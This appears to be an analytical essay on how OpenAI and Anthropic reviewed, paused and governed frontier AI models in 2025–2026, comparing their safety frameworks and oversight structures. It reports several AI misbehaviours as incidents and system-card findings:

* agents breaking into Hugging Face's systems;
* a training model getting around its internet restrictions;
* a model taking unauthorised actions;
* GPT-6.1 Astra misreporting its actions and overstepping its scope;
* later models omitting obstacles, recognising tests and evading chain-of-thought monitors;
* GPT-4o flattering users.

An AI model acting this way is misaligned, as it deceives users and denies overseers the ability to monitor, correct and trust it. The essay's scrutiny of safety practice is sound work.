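The GPT-4o update went through a working release review, but the review tested for the wrong thing. The one check that picked up the fault could not block the release. More testing time would have made little difference if the extra tests had measured the same things.

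The Preparedness Framework would not have filled this gap. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual harm to a lonely or unwell user fails at least one of those conditions. OpenAI had also just moved persuasion out of the framework and into its general policies on model behaviour. According to a passage CyberScoop quoted, the framework applies to a new or updated release only if that release has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not already cover. A change of personality would rarely reach such a threshold.

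OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release.

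This was a substantial change because it gave authority to the kind of evidence the company had overruled. The announcement did not specify how many testers had to object or name anyone outside the product organisation who would decide. If the same executives weigh the same two kinds of evidence, they can still choose the favourable numbers. A stronger rule would stop the launch when a set share of expert testers object, and require anyone who overrides them to give a written reason that the Safety Advisory Group can see.

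### A target for daily users

OpenAI had commercial reasons to favor user metrics. The New York Times reported in the same November article that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to staff in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced, and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

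The target was set in October, after the April decision, so it cannot explain that decision, and most consumer companies have a similar goal. OpenAI also wrote in August that it did not judge success by time spent in ChatGPT, and that it tracked whether people came back because this showed that the product was useful. Return visits often do show this, but people also came back more often with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, so the measure rises with flattery as well as with usefulness.

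In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, adding daily users is the task that is easy to measure. OpenAI has no equally precise measure of whether a conversation left someone worse off, and the harm can be serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and they were not confined to the April update.

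The 5% goal also made OpenAI's May 2025 promise harder to keep. A product manager who agrees to block a model because testers find it too flattering may be giving up the version most likely to meet the goal.

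## OpenAI after July 2026: safety reviews during training

Up to 2025, OpenAI's safety reviews mostly decided whether the public could use a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by using software tools. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident mainly involved a research model that the company kept for internal use. Nobody was asking to release that model, so a release review would not have stopped the break-in.

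### What the release gate left out

OpenAI's written rules focused on release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached Critical, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, based on definitions in Californian and European law, covered externally deployed models, and internal ones only "in some cases".

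This made sense when models mostly answered questions, because a dangerous answer did little harm until people outside the company could get it. An agent with tools can do harm while it is still being tested. On 1 September OpenAI acknowledged that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions "applies to both internal development and external deployment".

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained that it had focused on its staff's use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every test and training run in which a model used tools. Microsoft made a comparable judgment when it left a flaw unrepaired because the flaw fell outside its "security boundary". Both companies had a defensible idea of where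 the danger lay but looked less carefully everywhere else.

A safety review before internal use can catch only some faults, because others appear only once people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When a limited group of staff began using it, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

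### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, or sealed computing environments. OpenAI does not yet know whether a new model will behave as intended, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and continuously tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes.

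In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Isolation therefore protects less, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

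A company can send a model back more easily if it reviews the model before internal use rather than before release. Customers are not yet waiting for the model, and no one has sent out invitations to a launch party, as OpenAI's managers had for GPT-4o.

OpenAI also began to require a safety case before some of its research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries also use them. At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment.

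In its guidelines, OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training data and that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test, because rewarding an agent for cheating on a task trains it to cheat more. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. If they did, the model could earn a higher score by making its reasoning look acceptable, and staff would lose a way of noticing bad intentions. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work.

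Other recommendations concern the organisation. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi that summarises the guidelines, lists written dissents, audits, approval by senior leaders, the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, and public disclosure afterwards. The dissents take the form of a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. This gives staff a place to record doubts before the run starts. OpenAI's testers lacked such a place when some of them thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off.

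The newsletter said the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but that the company should count an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. Rasmussen's point about layers of protection supports this, because a company that records only actual harm would not notice its safety margin shrinking.

In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and a central control system blocked all the jobs it covered if the system itself failed. OpenAI probably did not reach aviation's level of rigour in six weeks, so an approved safety case may for now be closer to a thorough checklist than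 to what an aviation regulator would accept. The requirement still reverses the default, because researchers must get approval before they can run the job.

### Who decides, and what remains optional

According to thezvi's summary, the September guidelines name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers for a training run. This is better than leaving the decision to the person who wants the run. Thezvi would add the board and ordinary members of the technical staff, so that the approvals do not all come from one level of management.

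The reviews between stages are less definite. OpenAI wrote in November that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that assesses risk under the Preparedness Framework, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" makes this review optional. If staff judge a model ready for internal use without taking the decision to the group, they have not waived anything, so there is no waiver to record or report.

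OpenAI has a practical reason for this flexibility. A committee that had to review every determination would soon be reading summaries with as little detail as those that reached NASA's leaders. OpenAI could instead specify when the group must be involved, such as when a model is more capable than any before it or when someone has filed a dissent.

The August post sets a stricter rule for alarms. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. Ambiguous findings in a release review often lead to an argument instead.

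On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert and a reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as expected and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this was the kind of alarm the August rule covered, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI attributed part of the delay to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. The central control system now lets staff stop a job without relying on the job's own software.

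In August, OpenAI promised to extend the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described the changes as a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI does not appear to have put the new process into a revised framework by early December, and it still rates new models with the old framework's High and Critical levels. Much of what outsiders know about the new process therefore comes from blog posts. A company can depart from a blog post more easily than from a framework it has formally adopted, and in some places the law holds developers to their published frameworks.

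### What the stops cost

The new process has already delayed some of OpenAI's work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

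The September incident led to a second stop. IT之家 reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

Monitoring requires ongoing compute. Inference is the work of running a model to produce output, and OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. This is a much smaller commitment than the 20% of all its secured compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023. If a company has 100 units of compute and monitors the 30 that its agents use, monitoring takes about 6 units, while 20% of all its compute would be 20 units.

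But the monitoring requirement is better designed than the 2023 pledge. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, a less powerful OpenAI model than Astra. A manager who wants to train such a model has to find the compute for monitoring at the same time, and the compute needed grows automatically as the company runs more agents. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Altman said OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to monitoring, but he gave no figure for the research.

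Only part of this followed from a rule OpenAI had set in advance. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack capabilities, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. A threshold should prompt action like this without waiting for proof. The two pauses were instead decisions that managers made after something had gone wrong, and they could decide differently next time, particularly if a rival were further ahead.

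On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Their statement suggests that OpenAI may find it hard to keep pausing alone. Two developers face the same problem when each would delay a model if the other did.

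There was pressure in the other direction too. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who has criticised the company over safety reviews, called the pause a positive sign. If Freedman is right, employees who can easily find other jobs give a company a reason to keep its safety commitments, at least while they still work there.

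### A model that failed and one that passed

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

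Jain also described a trade-off. A model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is of little use, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this "laziness" than earlier models. But a model trained to persist may push past limits it should respect. OpenAI therefore turned down a model that was better in a way its customers would notice. This is some evidence that its reviews have become stronger, because in April 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o on the basis of favourable user data.

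The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell. It planned to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so little of the earlier work would be wasted. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product as well as a safety risk. Altman told CNBC the decision was part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be a model that customers love and OpenAI needs in order to catch up with a competitor, but that fails only on safety.

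OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results than GPT-6 Astra's on several kinds of professional work, at token prices 20% lower. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault.

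The two cases may differ in degree, and a model that omits an obstacle is not necessarily lying. But these results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra scored against a fixed standard or how much it improved on the cancelled model. A standard based on the previous release can also slip if each model is allowed to be slightly worse than the last in one respect, much as NASA came to tolerate more O-ring damage from flight to flight. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing the minimum scores it requires on honesty and scope before it tests the next model.

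The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use, so a good result gives reviewers less evidence of how the model will normally behave. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The newsletter's author is pessimistic about this kind of monitoring but accepts that monitors could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

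GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public release to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research, and OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattack capabilities. In response, the company introduced what it called its strongest safeguards yet, including tighter access to versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. It released the model despite both ratings because its framework allows release once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. That judgment depends heavily on tests and monitors that the model is getting better at recognising and evading.

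On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to place models on a common scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A score of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

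Perplexity would make a fairly clear trigger because it is a number, although developers would have to agree on which text to use. But it measures how capable a model is and gives little information about whether anyone can monitor the model. Developers would still need to test their monitors separately and decide which result would stop them from going further.

### Safety staff under research leaders

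While OpenAI was adding reviews, it also reorganized its safety staff. In July it merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a blog post by aidatumpoint that criticizes the change, quotes a memo in which Chen told staff that demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence". In August OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, whose members had helped to test GPT-4o.

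The pace of training is a serious argument for integrating safety and research teams. If graders can teach a model to cheat, the people who write them need to understand safety, and a separate team that sees the finished model weeks later will find the fault when it is hardest to fix. Safety staff who work with researchers every day also hear about problems sooner. When they find a flaw, a manager in charge of both groups can make fixing it one of the researchers' goals.

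Critics of the change worry more about who can overrule safety staff than about where those staff work. According to aidatumpoint, the reporting structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left OpenAI. Chen is responsible for producing better models, so a safety manager who wants to delay one has to persuade a superior whose main job suffers from the delay. If the head of safety on the September list of approvers is part of this structure, all three approvers belong to the research side of the company and share an interest in the run going ahead, though they may well disagree with one another.

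This worry has a precedent at Boeing, where many of the employees who checked aircraft on behalf of the FAA felt undue pressure, even though they knew the work well. OpenAI could get both knowledge and independence by keeping safety researchers inside the training teams and giving final approval to someone who reports to the board committee and whose pay does not depend on release dates. Microsoft came closer to this arrangement, because its advisers worked alongside product teams but belonged to a central security group.

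### Outside assessors

OpenAI also invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study its internal monitoring. Each placed one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they could not take its devices off the premises. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

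OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive material, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not reliably tell what was missing.

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as Anthropic had just pledged to do. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. It linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it had signed in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

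Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

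METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and can choose what to investigate. It will also assess whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour, although the two organisations were still discussing the scope of that work in November. Transluce will check whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are adequate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

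The assessors get much that outsiders rarely see, including intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's terms also improve on those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

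Even so, Apollo can see much less than an employee can. Its access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

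Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

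OpenAI has a fair reason to protect its secrets, because an assessor who works with several developers could carry ideas from one to another. That reason does less to justify restricting conversations about safety. At Boeing, employees' complaints never reached the directors. An employee who thinks managers dismissed a warning is unlikely to ask those managers for permission to tell Apollo. OpenAI could let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about safety and still review the assessor's report for trade secrets before publication.

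OpenAI still decides whether a model advances, so the assessors' influence depends on what they can publish. Most of the first phase examines models and safeguards. Transluce also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready for the public. This would show whether an unfavourable result delays a release.

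## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause under conditions it set in advance, whereas OpenAI decided on its 2026 pauses after something had gone wrong. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model became dangerously capable before the company had suitable safeguards, Anthropic would stop building more capable models, or delay their release, until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without having announced a pause under it.

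### What would trigger a pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess was at ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to someone building a weapon. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

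At each level, Anthropic had to be able to protect a model from theft before training it, and had to guard against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used it. The promise therefore covered internal use, which OpenAI's reviews largely left out until 2026.

A model could still cross a danger level between two tests, so Anthropic built in a buffer. It would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods.) It would also set the tests so that a model failed them at about a sixth of the effective compute that worried the company. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, models would start to fail at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again at 396, and would fail while still well short of 600.

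If a test triggered and the stricter safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to pause and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious, staff could write a better one, but they had to formally amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

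In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said it would not count the danger from other companies' models when judging how much danger its own model added, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. In an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

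### Who could approve, object and amend

A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was in charge of carrying out the policy. Every quarter the officer reported to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors, and had to point out any shortcomings. From October 2024, staff also wrote a capability report on what a model could do and a safeguards report on how well Anthropic could contain it. The chief executive and the officer made the decision and informed the board and the trust.

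As at OpenAI, the person with the final say over safety also ran the business, but changing the rules took more people. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The original version also required the board's approval. Managers could not formally waive the promise alone, which made it closer to a binding requirement than OpenAI's compute pledge was. But the board could change the promise whenever it agreed with the managers, and it only had to consult the trust.

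Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it. The board hears about reports every quarter, whether or not Anthropic substantiates them. Boeing's directors had no such channel before the 737 MAX crashes.

The company also reviewed its own compliance after the first year. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this had created much risk. It then extended the time allowed between regular tests from three months to six and dropped the requirement for a specific buffer.

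Anthropic had reasons for both changes. Staff had been testing often to meet the three-month interval when they could have been improving the tests, and nobody knew how to measure the buffer reliably. Three days hardly matter, but the buffer mattered a great deal because it made a pause come before the danger. Anthropic could have kept it by testing more often or setting an earlier trigger to allow for the uncertainty, though this would have caused more false alarms.

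### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models were dangerous enough to need them. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was that dangerous. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers for help with weapons of mass destruction.

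The safeguards were ready, so the policy allowed the release without a pause. This was arguably the promise's main success. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The plans covered access controls, real-time classifiers, slower checks for patterns of misuse, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A team asking for engineers to build these safeguards could point out that the next model might not ship without them. Anthropic later called this kind of "forcing function" a past success of the policy. This is the company's own assessment, but the dates are consistent with it.

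Anthropic had also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before the release. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the thieves it had to stop, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees acting for themselves. Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak that works for everyone than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

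Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected publicly that Anthropic had weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, since the excluded group might include a large share of the staff. In March, with the deadline approaching, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define its tests for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels, and said it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

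Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is plausible, and the same edit would have attracted little suspicion a year earlier. Its timing was a problem because outsiders could not tell whether the company had rethought the threat or run out of time. Anthropic could avoid this by waiting, say, 90 days before any change that loosens the policy takes effect, or by not applying the change to a model it is already testing.

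Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would oblige the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which removed the unconditional promise to pause. The timing fits the problem of time inconsistency, since the temptation to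 drop a promise is strongest just before it becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because one company cannot control the total risk from AI. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" "unilaterally".

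This reverses the 2023 footnote, under which Anthropic could not justify having dangerous models by pointing to other companies' dangerous models. The table compares the original policy with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a pause | A test result, set below the danger level | Anthropic's judgment about its model and its competitors |
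| If safeguards are not ready | Training or release stops | Work stops only under stated conditions about competitors |
| Who can let work continue | The board, by amending the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust too if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| Who learns of departures | The board and trust, every quarter | Also the public, in reports every three to six months |

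Two kinds of document replaced the promise. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it grades itself on them in public and tries not to weaken a goal just because it expects to miss it. In Google's terms, Anthropic replaced a committed goal with several aspirational ones.

Even so, some of the goals are demanding. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence in February that it could do this by January 2027, but finished in October. An earlier goal was easier because it only required Anthropic to launch some ambitious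 security projects, which it did within about six weeks of publishing version 3.0.

The second is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months how dangerous its models are, what protections it has and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers some internal models as well as public ones. If Anthropic considers a model's risk high in absolute terms, it must say so even if competitors' models are just as risky. The board and the trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends largely on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, which is the argument most open to abuse.

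Outside scrutiny is more limited. The policy requires an external review only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the completely unredacted report. Anthropic then narrowed this to at least 200 people, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions. This change weakened an internal check, though probably for a good security reason.

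### The significant lead

Version 3.0 still includes a promise to delay, but it applies only to "highly capable" models, and what Anthropic must do for such a model depends on its competitors. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research has probably helped to double the overall pace of progress.

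If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither duty applies if even one close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic lacks such evidence about its competitors, which is likely because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret.

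Anthropic's reasoning supports an exception for when a rival is careless, but gives much less support for one when it is unclear whether a rival is careless. OpenAI's clause on competitors' conduct lets it adjust its requirements only after another developer has released a high-risk system, whereas Anthropic does not have to wait for good evidence about its rivals.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of the trigger. In July it specified that AI must speed up overall progress, so help from AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not count. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That seems close to the threshold, but if METR was comparing actual progress with what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, the figure does not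 show whether overall progress has doubled.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about the dangers of racing. Anthropic judges whether a pause is necessary, and its commercial lead gives it a great deal to lose from one, although that is not the kind of lead that triggers the promise.

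The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the Risk Reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies publishing them, but he worries that a company could easily game such a report. Even a candid report doesn't by itself prevent anything, since Anthropic could disclose that a model is dangerous and still decide to train the next one.

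### Pauses that nobody required

If version 3.0 was an excuse to keep going, Anthropic would probably have avoided costly pauses afterwards. If the company only wanted to stop promising what it could not guarantee, it would probably still have paused when it saw a good reason. In April, shortly after the rewrite, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and events soon tested whether it would.

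In late July 2026 Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but only for some of its riskier training. Version 3 did not require either step. The 2023 version might not have required them either, because its promise to pause depended on tests of dangerous capability, and these incidents were failures in how people and models behaved.

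The summer pauses favour the kinder interpretation only slightly, because both companies faced public alarm about rogue agents and OpenAI stopped some of its training at about the same time. Anthropic therefore risked falling less far behind than it would have by stopping alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He warned that powerful misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In 2023, Anthropic had called harm on that scale a catastrophe and promised to pause rather than risk it.

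He did not restore that promise. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. The evaluators can check whether the company follows its stated practices, but they cannot stop a training run. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic's evaluators nor OpenAI's have an employee's full access.

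The position was consistent with what Anthropic had said earlier in the year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral* reported in June that the company thought a pause would buy useful time but that no single company could manage the risk. Amodei also noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The legal difficulty is a good reason why Anthropic could not arrange a joint slowdown by itself, but it does not explain why the company could not promise a short slowdown of its own.

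On 30 November Anthropic did slow down alone. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its safety work was not satisfactory by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. In the meantime, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly". They came within days of the company's stock market debut, when investors were paying unusually close attention.

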